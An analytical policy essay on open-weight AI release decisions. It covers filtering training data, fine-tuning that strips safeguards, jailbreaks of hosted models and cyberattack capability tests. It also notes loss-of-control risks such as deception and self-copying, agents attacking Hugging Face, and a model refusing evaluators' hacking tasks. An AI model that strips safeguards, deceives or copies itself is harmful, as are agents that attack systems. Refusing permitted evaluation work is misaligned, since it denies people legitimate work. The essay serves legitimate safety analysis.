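The remaining measures either take effect before publication or depend on other people. A developer can remove hazardous material from the training data and try to make safeguards harder to undo. It can also publish a filter with the weights. Anyone can switch the filter off, but it still protects honest users from accidents. Hosting sites can check uploads, although Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people often upload modified copies without the original limits on use. Hidden markers in the weights may help investigators trace a copy to its original model, but a capable user can remove these too.

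### One model, released in two ways

Suppose a company has a model called Heron that is very good at programming. The company has 100 test tasks, each of which asks the model to break into a copy of a widely used program. Before testing starts, the company decides that completing 25 of them would put a model over the yellow line for cyberattacks. These numbers are invented because the framework contains none.

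The company first considers offering Heron as a hosted service, which would run on the company's own servers, behind filters, and only for people with accounts. The evaluators test the service as a customer would receive it, try hard to jailbreak it, and get it to complete 6 tasks. If they have missed a jailbreak, the company can block it later. If Heron turns out to find serious flaws in real programs, the company can restrict that use while the programs' makers fix the flaws. The hosted service is in the green zone. The company might also offer security firms a version with fewer refusals, which would complete more tasks and fall in the yellow zone. This could still be acceptable, because the company would know who was using it and could watch for abuse.

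Next, the company considers publishing the weights. It could not count on filters or accounts after that, so the evaluators remove Heron's refusals and give an expert team several weeks to make it better at breaking into software. This version completes 38 tasks, so the same model would be well over the yellow line as a download.

The evaluators do the same with the best available open model, and it completes 12. Releasing Heron's weights would therefore make attackers much more capable, and defenders have had no time to prepare. The company keeps Heron hosted, lets vetted security firms use it to find and repair flaws, and postpones its decision on the weights. If Heron had been able to break into a well-defended network without human help, and the company had set that as its red line, the company would have suspended the release.

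If the best existing open model had completed 33 tasks, Heron would have added only five but would still be over the yellow line. Tse and colleagues tell developers to weigh the added risk against the added benefit. They give no rule for a model that is dangerous in absolute terms but adds little to what is already available, so companies would probably make different decisions about releasing one.

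Marginal analysis has a related weakness when many companies release models one after another. Five releases that each added five tasks would take the best open model from 12 tasks to 37, and at every step the developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. The framework warns that small increases can build up this way and asks developers to review the trend periodically. However, a single developer has little reason to hold back when its competitors will raise the total anyway.

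### How long safeguards last

The weakest premise in the case for publishing a capable model under risk management is that safeguards built into the weights will last. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) concludes that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model. Developers can only hope to make this laborious enough to deter attackers.

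Safeguards that a developer adds late in training have a particularly poor record. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer Z.ai, found it could weaken the model's refusals while the model still performed most normal tasks. Attempts to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous facts have often hidden the facts without erasing them.

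Filtering the training data is more promising because it is meant to keep the model from learning the facts at all. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). They trained one model on all the text. For the others, they first searched every document for terms associated with hazardous biology. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to cause concern and stayed in the training data.

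The stricter filter removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and restored the harmless ones, so the filter removed only 4.96% of that phase. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The researchers tested the filtered models with a public set of four-choice questions on subjects such as virology, which experts had written as a fairly harmless proxy for knowledge about weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a separate, harder version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others.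 The filtered models scored at about chance on this version, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

Next, the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them on about 300 million tokens of it for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). The models remained substantially resistant, whereas earlier defences, added after the main training, had typically given way within a few hundred steps or fewer. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge, but it quickly undid the strongest of the added defences that the researchers tried. The Wikipedia result matters for honest companies that adapt a model to their own work.

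These are the best results so far for a safeguard that stays with the weights, but O'Brien and colleagues are careful not to overstate them. The ten-thousand-step attack took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more. The researchers think the real obstacle may be getting good training material, since the public test and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce. They do not know how much such material an attacker would need, and a state weapons programme might already have it.

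A filtered model can still use information it did not learn in training. When the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer, it did well on questions it could not otherwise answer. A second kind of defence reduced this ability, but no defence they tried withstood further training and supplied text together. They point out that someone who can find the right passage has less need of the model. This argument is fair for simple facts but weaker when the user needs the model to combine many papers or plan a series of steps.

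The largest uncertainty is whether the method works on models that companies want to release. The test models could not compete with other open models of their size, and Kimi K3 has about four hundred times as many parameters. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody yet knows whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need much stricter filtering. Mistakes are also expensive, because a developer may not notice that the filter has failed until after a long training run.

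In their review of the research, Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when developers remove text on an entire scientific or engineering field, less well for narrow scientific topics, and poorly for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. One attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective. The review shares its two lead authors with *Deep Ignorance*, so they are not fully independent works, but the review does report results that count against filtering.

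Tse and colleagues are more confident than this evidence justifies. They cite three studies for the claim that models trained on filtered data resist tampering far better than models corrected after training. One of those studies filtered out toxic and generally harmful text. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked models from that study, they found that filtering had not consistently made the models harder to retrain for harm. They suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge from a model but not a general willingness to cooperate.

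If this is right, the premise is strongest for biology, where a developer can remove a specialised body of knowledge without losing most of its customers, and much weaker for cyberattacks. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can limit an ability so closely tied to a useful one, since breaking into software and defending it draw on the same skills. A company that removed those skills would also remove much of what makes its model good at programming. So a developer deciding whether to publish the weights of a model like Heron should assume that an attacker will get its full ability to carry out cyberattacks.

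### Who sets the limits

Several objections concern the decisions the framework leaves to developers. Under the framework, thresholds should be lower for open weights than for hosted models, but it gives no numbers, so a company can look at its results and then decide they are acceptable. By contrast, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

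Supporters can reply that any number would be somewhat arbitrary. METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. A fixed test score would also become outdated as defences improve and other models appear. These are good reasons not to set one permanent number for every developer, but a company can still publish its own limit before it tests a particular model, as Heron's developer did.

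The lack of numbers also makes the method ambiguous. A company that measures what an attacker could extract has already allowed for the loss of its safeguards, so it is unclear whether it should lower the threshold as well. Publication also increases the number of possible attackers and removes oversight, which are reasons to lower it, but a careless company might count the loss of safeguards twice or not at all.

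The framework is also voluntary, so a cautious developer may hold back a model only to see a competitor publish something similar. This problem is central to *Beyond the Binary*, a parallel European proposal by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They too reject a simple choice between open and closed models. They want a tiered system in which more capable models face stricter conditions and developers publish weights only with "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated".

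Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* uses gpt-oss to illustrate the problem. OpenAI delayed the model in July 2025 for extra testing, trained a version to perform malicious tasks, and published the weights after concluding that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing models. No outside body oversaw that decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The European proposal would combine common release standards with better safeguards and a more resilient society. It might later limit some weights to verified users with approved purposes.

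The European and Chinese proposals complement each other. Tse and colleagues give developers more detailed instructions for assessing a model, while Özcan and colleagues pay more attention to the governments and standards bodies that could require every developer to assess its models. A voluntary method can be useful before such rules exist, because customers can ask whether a company followed it and regulators can adopt parts of it later. In December 2026, DeepSeek published its own conditions for withholding weights, which shows that at least one other leading Chinese developer was willing to accept limits in principle. However, none of this would restrain a company that expected to gain by publishing first.

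The framework is also open to doubt because three of its eight contributors worked for Z.ai, which profits from open release. Its main example of a well-staged release is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and the source is Z.ai's own statement. Staging gave defenders time to prepare, but Anthropic's later test suggests that it did not make the model's refusals durable once the weights were public.

On the other hand, a developer knows which tests are practical, and other Chinese companies may listen more readily to a competitor than to an outside critic. Z.ai has also endorsed the principle that a developer should suspend the release of a model that crosses a red line, so outsiders can now hold the company to it. Tse and colleagues thank several outside experts for comments, including Stephen Casper, a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*. Such comments are useful, but they don't replace an auditor who has access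 to the model and the power to publish an unfavourable result.

### Loss of control

The final objection is that the framework leaves loss of control out of its analysis for lack of evidence that openness makes it worse. The organisations behind the Chinese frameworks take this risk seriously. Concordia AI's monitoring platform tracks loss of control as one of four risk areas, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported in a headline in *AI Safety in China* that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control "stagnates". Shanghai AI Laboratory has also developed tests for loss of control. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* covers strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication.

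Such tests can show that a model behaves dangerously without showing that publishing its weights increases the danger. The exclusion is therefore consistent with marginal-risk analysis. Openness may even help, since Casper and colleagues note that R1's release let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model.

Lack of evidence is a weaker defence when a decision cannot be reversed. Some downloaded copies may run with wide permissions and no monitoring, and a model that tried to copy itself could do so more easily if its weights were already available for download. These arguments are based on how the technology works, and nobody has yet measured how much they matter in practice, but a cautious developer would want to examine them before releasing the weights.

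The framework is not entirely consistent on this point. It keeps the general framework's red line for loss of control, so a model that crossed it could not be published. Developers are also asked to disclose how they monitor a model's reasoning, because a model might form a harmful intention while its visible answers look harmless. But the framework gives no method for judging how publication would change the risk of loss of control. A developer could partly address this by running existing tests for deception and self-copying on the altered versions it already makes for worst-case analysis.

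## The case for withholding the most capable models

Some critics of open release doubt that testing can ever justify publishing a very capable model. Their argument has three premises: publishing weights is irreversible, AI models will eventually be able to help people cause very serious harm, and no safeguard in the weights will stop a determined user. If all three are true, there are some models whose weights nobody should publish. A person can accept this conclusion and still want developers to publish nearly all other models.

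### Why a mistaken release is worse than a mistaken delay

A company that wrongly delays a harmless model loses some months of benefit and can then publish it, but one that wrongly publishes a dangerous model can't correct the mistake, because it cannot recall the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model brings one unit of benefit a month, and that if the model has a hidden dangerous ability, publication will lead to a disaster that does 200 units of harm. The company could first run the model as a hosted service for six months, which would give up six units of benefit but provide an even chance of discovering the dangerous ability if it exists. If the probability of such an ability is 10%, waiting prevents 10 units of harm on average (half of 10% of 200), which is more than the six units given up, so the company should wait. At 5%, waiting prevents only 5 units, and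 the company should publish at once.

So the case for withholding weights depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, not only on whether a release can be reversed. The example also justifies only a delay. A company would have reason to withhold the weights permanently only if the ability stayed dangerous after defenders had time to prepare. That is plausible for help with a biological weapon, because a new vaccine takes much longer to produce and distribute than a software update. It is less plausible for a hacking ability that depends on flaws programmers can fix.

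A published model can become more dangerous as people find better ways to train it and connect it to new tools, so the decision to release it also covers abilities that nobody can test yet. But a developer that delays release may permanently lose customers who build their products on a competitor's model, which is a serious loss for a Chinese company that cannot easily sell access abroad.

### Whether the models will be dangerous enough

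The claim about serious harm is a forecast, so it could be true even if every model available today were harmless. James Zhang's 2026 master's thesis at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes tests that OpenAI ran before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about the practical laboratory knowledge that matters for biological risk, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. These scores suggest that open-weight models were not far behind closed ones in this field, but they do not show that a novice could make a weapon, because answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it.

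According to the same thesis, in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Chen Long (2026) claims in the Caixin column *大模型产业的开源与闭源之争* that by July several open models matched the later Claude Opus 4.7 at programming and multi-step tasks. If he is right, open models may already be as generally capable as the model for which Anthropic could not exclude this danger. This inference is weak, because Chen was writing an opinion column, skill at programming does not imply skill with pathogens, and failing to rule out a danger is different from finding one.

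The forecast has firmer support for cyberattacks, because Anthropic has already withheld its Mythos model from the public after judging its hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. Open models have tended to follow closed ones within months, so an open-weight developer will probably soon have a comparable model and have to decide whether to release the weights.

The remaining premise, that safeguards fail against a determined user, is well supported for open weights. Even filtered training data, the most durable safeguard so far, only makes attacks harder, and it offers little protection against hacking. Closed models are also vulnerable. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's refusals across many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can repair these weaknesses, but until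 they do, a badly guarded closed model may be nearly as useful to attackers as an open one. The case for withholding weights therefore assumes that the developer will use the control it keeps to fix such weaknesses.

### Huang's negative list and Chen's tiers

Chinese legal scholars have proposed rules that would put this conclusion into practice. The strictest proposal that Cheung and Wang describe comes from Huang Li, who wrote a 2026 article on open-source models with support from a major project of China's National Social Science Fund. Huang wants the government to draw up a negative list, which would permit anything it doesn't forbid. It would bar developers from publishing a model's weights if people could use them to work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in systems.

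The entry on vulnerabilities in Huang's list is very broad, because finding flaws is a normal part of programming. Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, has released a family of open-weight models called Antares to help programmers find and repair flaws in their code. Read literally, the list would bar a Chinese company from doing the same. It would also bar both Heron, the invented model in the previous section that completed 38 of 100 hacking tasks after expert retraining, and the existing open model that completed 12. A workable version would have to set limits on how much help a model may give, and to whom.

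Chen Bing, of Nankai University, proposed a more graduated scheme at the Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Developers of "basic and general-purpose" open-source technology would only have to file information about it with the regulator. "Strategic and frontier" technology would have to pass a security assessment and would be subject to substantive export controls. "Core technology bearing on national security" would in principle stay closed, although Chen would allow a limited opening within a strictly controlled scope. The court hosted the discussion, but that gives the scheme no legal force.

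Huang would decide which models to withhold by the harm people could do with the weights, whereas Chen would decide by how important the technology is to the country. Chen's scheme could therefore block the release of a model that designs excellent computer chips, because it is core technology, even if it did not help anyone cause harm. It could also allow the release of a model that helps criminals attack foreign hospitals, because officials might not regard such attacks as a matter of China's national security.

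His middle tier also has a practical problem. Export controls usually let officials approve one customer and refuse another, but publishing weights amounts to exporting them to everyone. An official deciding whether to license publication can't exclude the buyers who would never get an individual licence.

### The milder tiering

Three other scholars also favour rules that vary with the level and type of a model, but Cheung and Wang write that Huang goes further than these three. Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led the drafting of a Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, an unofficial text meant as a reference for legislators. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI law institute in Beijing, published an article with He Jiaxin in 2025 on legal safeguards for responsible innovation in open-source AI.

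The third, Zhang Huibin, differs most visibly from Huang. In their June 2026 article, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei complain that the licences for open weights depart from the traditional spirit of open source and no longer fit the name. They want to expand open release through legal rules, public infrastructure and self-government by developer communities, so that open weights become a resource for the whole economy.

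Zhang and Xu also treat irreversibility partly as an advantage, concluding that Chinese models can spread worldwide in a way American regulators will find hard to block. A US rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government rescinded it before it took effect. Chinese regulators would find it equally hard to stop the spread, which is why Huang wants a decision before publication.

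*颠覆性技术开源模式的伦理治理挑战*, a Chinese article on the ethics of open AI and open synthetic biology, proposes "dynamic" risk grading, in which a technology's grade changes as its risk does. This suits a fast-moving field better than a fixed list, which might still bar a model long after programmers have fixed the flaws it could exploit. However, while a regulator can lower a withheld model's grade and allow its release, raising the grade of an open-weights model has little effect once people have downloaded it.

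### Three models in Chen's scheme

Even for ByteDance's small video-captioning model, which seems like an easy case, it is unclear who would have to file, because the model is a derivative of Qwen. If every derivative needed its own filing, Qwen alone would require well over a hundred thousand, mostly from people abroad who have no reason to comply. If only the original developer had to file, nobody would check whether someone had turned a harmless model into a harmful one.

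Kimi K3 is harder to classify. It is a general-purpose model, which suggests filing, but *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2026) describes it as close to the world's leading closed models, which suggests a security assessment. It most naturally fits the middle tier. Moonshot AI announced the model on 16 July 2026 and posted the full weights on 27 July, so an assessment that began with the announcement would have had eleven days, unless the company delayed the release to allow more time. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot also published three of its core training tools. These might need their own assessment, because Chen's categories refer to technology in general. The tools could help a foreign competitor train a better model, though they can't directly help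 anyone attack a hospital.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, said he was surprised that Beijing still allowed the open release of a model as capable as K3. Under Chen's scheme, officials who shared Ball's concern could argue that K3 belongs in the top tier. City officials who promote K3 as an achievement would presumably disagree, and the two sides could not settle the question from Chen's wording.

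The third case is a hypothetical small model that a university trains to design proteins. Of the three, it has the strongest safety reason for an assessment, because it might help a trained biologist design a toxin, but it is the least likely to get one. It is useless for programming, cheap to run and far from the frontier in general ability, so a regulator who sorts models by size or overall test scores would ask only for a filing. Huang's list would probably cover it, but Chen's scheme would do so only if the regulator looked at dangerous abilities separately.

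### SaferAI and CNAS

Outside China, the argument is usually about misuse alone. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2 led him to add that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", because the most capable models may refuse to help an attacker. A regulator who uses the word "frontier" in Chen's middle tier to decide which models to examine could therefore choose the wrong ones.

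*Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is more cautious. It warns that some release decisions will be wrong because nobody can measure dangerous abilities reliably. If a badly set threshold lets a model through, people everywhere can adapt it for cyberattacks or biological design. The Wire China, which first published the essay, introduced it by saying that limits on open weights "may now be necessary". That falls well short of Papadatos's general rule, and it leaves open who should set the limits.

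Government bodies in Britain and the United States have also recognised that restricting the release of frontier weights is one of the strongest safeguards, but according to James Zhang, they have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

### Drawing a line without reliable tests

CNAS's warning can also count against withholding. If tests are unreliable, a strict threshold will block harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and people who would have used the harmless ones well will lose access to them. If the threshold is loose, dangerous models will get through and everyone will have false confidence.

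Advocates of withholding can answer that wrongly barring a model is easier to correct than wrongly releasing one, because a regulator can still allow a barred model's release a year later. This is a good reply when the evidence is mixed, but taken far enough it would support requiring proof that a model is safe. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger in an AI system, but "cannot show that it is safe". He did not expect any amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future. If he is right, requiring proof of safety would bar every model indefinitely. Advocates who want to withhold only some models therefore need a rule based on positive evidence of danger, and such a rule will sometimes miss a dangerous model.

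More precise questions would reduce the errors. James Zhang proposes that, before testing, developers describe the attacker they have in mind using six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Huang's phrase about weights that people "could use" to find vulnerabilities means little until someone specifies which people. A student with a laptop and a free weekend might get nothing from a model that saves a well-funded team months of work. A regulator could bar models that make the student dangerous and be less strict about those that help only the team, since such a team has other options. James Zhang does not say how much risk is acceptable, so his method would clarify disagreements about how much risk to accept but not settle them.

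### Attackers and defenders

Open weights can also protect people. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. An open model would appeal to the victim of such an attack because closed models may refuse to analyse malicious code. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, refused so many of SaferAI's hacking tasks that the testers could not finish. A victim may also hesitate to send details of a break-in to an outside supplier, especially when that supplier's own agents are the intruders.

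Papadatos's reply that attackers adapt faster than institutions such as hospitals is part of a broader argument about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to protect every possible route. Attackers can also tolerate an unreliable model because a failed attempt does them little harm, whereas a hospital that let the same model change its network settings could shut down its own systems. James Zhang cites an early poll suggesting that experts increasingly think AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

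Defenders have some advantages that this comparison leaves out. A software company can search its own source code for flaws before it sells the product. If it finds a flaw later, one update can protect every customer who installs it. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new model therefore depends largely on how quickly people install updates, and clinics and small firms are often slow. Defenders are in an even weaker position in biology, because no comparable update exists for human bodies.

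Advocates of withholding also point out that defenders don't need published weights, because a developer can give security teams early access to a hosted model while keeping attackers out. That would probably have worked for Hugging Face, a large and well-known company. It works less well for a small hospital, or for an organisation in a country that the developer's government distrusts. The July attack is good evidence that a strong open model can help in an emergency, but we can't infer from one successful defence how many attacks the same weights made possible.

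### Who holds the withheld models

Withholding the best models gives more power to the companies that develop them and to their governments. Chen Long writes that early in 2026 many people expected Anthropic and OpenAI to dominate the industry together, until July's strong open models changed the outlook. *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua, describes how people had similarly believed that advanced AI would belong almost entirely to closed models. In a commentary on Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of Global Times, Wang Yuanfeng describes the American preference for closed models as an attempt to keep an "absolute advantage" and win alone. In Xinhua's report on the World Internet Conference of November 2026, Alibaba's chairman, Joseph Tsai, says that only open source can spread AI widely. Alibaba profits when developers adopt its models, but American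 companies have just as strong an interest in the opposite view.

Openness is a weaker remedy for concentrated power than these comments imply. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) says that open weights are not a panacea for democratising AI. *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), by the same three scholars, adds that technology giants can use openness to entrench their power. A company that owns data centres can give away a huge model and earn money by running it for customers who lack the hardware. A narrow ban would also leave universities and small companies with access to all but the few most capable models.

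Those few models, however, would give their owners the most power. Under Chen's top tier, the Chinese state and its chosen companies could use models that nobody outside could inspect, and state officials would also decide which models to keep closed. Developers could let independent researchers test withheld models under supervision, which would help find dangerous abilities but would not distribute the power more widely. Advocates of withholding have to accept this concentration of power, which is easier to justify for a model that helps people make pathogens than for one that is very good at programming. A country that withholds its models alone also loses influence to competitors abroad, which gives Chinese officials a reason to keep any list of withheld models short.

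## How much misuse risk Chinese open models add

Even a short list of withheld models is worth its cost only if publishing those models would add a lot of harm. Marginal risk, the comparison that Tse and colleagues ask developers to make, is a difference in expected harm over the same period:

marginal risk = E(harm | weights published) − E(harm | weights withheld)

E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The result may be negative because defenders can use a published model too. The first term alone is the absolute risk, which can be high even when the marginal risk is low.

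Nobody can observe the harm both with and without a model's release, since a developer either publishes the model or doesn't. Evaluators compare abilities instead. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI staff studied the company's own open-weight model and used the term "differential harm" for the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Abilities are easier to test than harm, but they lead to harm only if somebody wants to use them and can reach a victim.

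All three positions can accept this definition, but they disagree mainly about the second term, the harm that would occur without the release. Those who see open release as national strategy expect a good deal of harm with or without any particular Chinese model, because attackers can use American models, older open models or their own skills. Advocates of risk management want to estimate the term separately for each release. Advocates of withholding point out that developers control part of it, since companies use each other's releases to justify their own.

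### What a six-month lag gives an attacker

To see the effect of a lag, suppose an American company finishes a hosted model in January that can find 100 serious flaws in common software that earlier tools had missed. In July, a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model with the same skill. By then, defenders using the hosted model have repaired 60 of the flaws, so 40 remain.

If anyone could buy access to the hosted model, some attackers will have got past its safeguards. Suppose they can already find 25 of the remaining 40 flaws. The open model then gives them the other 15, and privacy as well. If the American company had admitted only selected security teams, attackers would have found none of these flaws, and the open model would give them all 40. The Chinese release and the lag are the same in both cases, but in the second the release adds more than twice as many flaws to what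 attackers can find.

Restricting the hosted model is still reasonable, since it kept attackers away from the flaws for six months. But it also means fewer defenders can use the model, and if they repair only 40 flaws by July, attackers will have 60 to exploit.

How long the added risk lasts depends on other developers. If a competitor would have published an equally good open model in September anyway, the July release gives attackers access two months earlier, and its marginal risk is the harm from those two months. The July copies will still work years later, but attackers would have had an equivalent model by then. If no competitor would have published one, the added risk lasts as long as some of the flaws remain unpatched on some computers.

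Real releases fall between the two cases. Anyone can pay for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so an open model at its level resembles the first case. An open model as good as Mythos, which Anthropic kept from the public, would be closer to the second, at least while similarly capable hosted models stay restricted or well filtered.

### The gap in hacking tests

The most detailed public estimate of the lag is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which tested skills such as finding flaws in programs and breaking weak encryption. Eighteen tasks suited someone with technical training but little security experience, and eight normally required more than ten years in the field.

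Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In tests of open models from January to September 2025, UK AISI had found that they lagged closed models by six to ten months.

UK AISI also ran a longer test called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was released. UK AISI's overall figure of a four-to-seven-month lag for the two open models therefore somewhat understates DeepSeek's lag on long attacks.

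A lag in months is also an awkward measure of danger, because the same number of months can cover a small or large difference in ability. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded. The institute says its estimate can't predict whether open models will repeat them. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, such as biology, from hacking tests. UK AISI has no model to sell, but a shrinking gap helps it persuade British organisations to improve their defences, which is part of its purpose.

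The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reached a similar result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking and equal overall to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. By contrast, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had impressed Silicon Valley by matching the newer Opus 4.8 on agentic work, in which a model takes many actions on its own to complete a task. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private so that developers could not train on it, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6. Scores on public tests may therefore make the lag look shorter than it is.

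CAISI used two hacking tests. In ExploitBench, the model gets a flawed version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the patch that fixes the flaw. It then has to build the most powerful attack it can. CTF-Archive consists of difficult puzzles from a training platform for hackers.

| Model | Access | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | selected users | 57.2% | 65.6% |
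| GPT-5.5 | hosted | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | hosted | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | open weights | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | open weights | no result | 32% (estimate) |

ExploitBench measures how well a model can turn patches into attacks, a skill that makes the lag less useful to defenders as time to prepare. An attacker can learn from a patch where the flaw was, so a model with this skill is dangerous to everyone who has not yet installed the patch, even if the software company repaired the flaw months ago.

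To compare models across many tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has an even chance. On CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. The method puts very different tests on one scale, but it reduces a model's skill to a single number. V4-Pro, which did respectably on UK AISI's short tasks and badly on the long attack, shows what such a number can hide.

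In these tests, CAISI switched off the outer filters on the American models to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers cannot do this, so an attacker who has to work around the filters on GPT-5.5 may get much less from it than the table's 40.7% suggests.

CAISI has its own interests as part of the Department of Commerce, which put Zhipu on the Entity List and so might welcome evidence that Chinese models are both weaker and less safe than American ones. But its estimate for GLM-5.2 agrees with UK AISI's result on the short tasks and with *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security company Irregular. Irregular places the model in a similar range to Opus 4.6 but finds it less reliable. GLM-5.2 solved none of the problems in one of Irregular's suites of long attacks. It often surveyed the target or completed an early stage, then failed to build on that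 progress.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that this weakness on long tasks arises because open models can look strong but lack some of the closed models' ability to generalise. Clark has a commercial interest in this view, since Anthropic sells a closed model, although he also stresses that the gap in hacking is shrinking. UK AISI more cautiously notes that a model may stall because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going, and that its test cannot distinguish between these causes.

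### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Newer models soon overtook GLM-5.2. CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model to date, though still behind the leading American ones. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested its successor, Kimi K3, before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

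On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious result in that test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it for none.

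However, K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks without help once someone has given it access and directed it to attack. The simulated network had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network should be harder to attack. An ability to carry out long attacks alone would also matter for loss of control, although K3 was following instructions here. UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary because the way they had to run K3 limited them to a few tests, and its overall hacking score depends on ExploitBench alone.

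In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had come close to the American frontier. Its developer, Z.ai, warned about the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that the company published the model's scores on ExploitBench and another hacking test, CyberGym. A developer's own scores are weaker evidence than a government test because impressive numbers attract customers, but these scores are reason enough not to assume that July's gap still holds. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within days by warning about open models that hack at or near the state of the art. OpenAI competes with such models, so it too stands to gain from the alarm.

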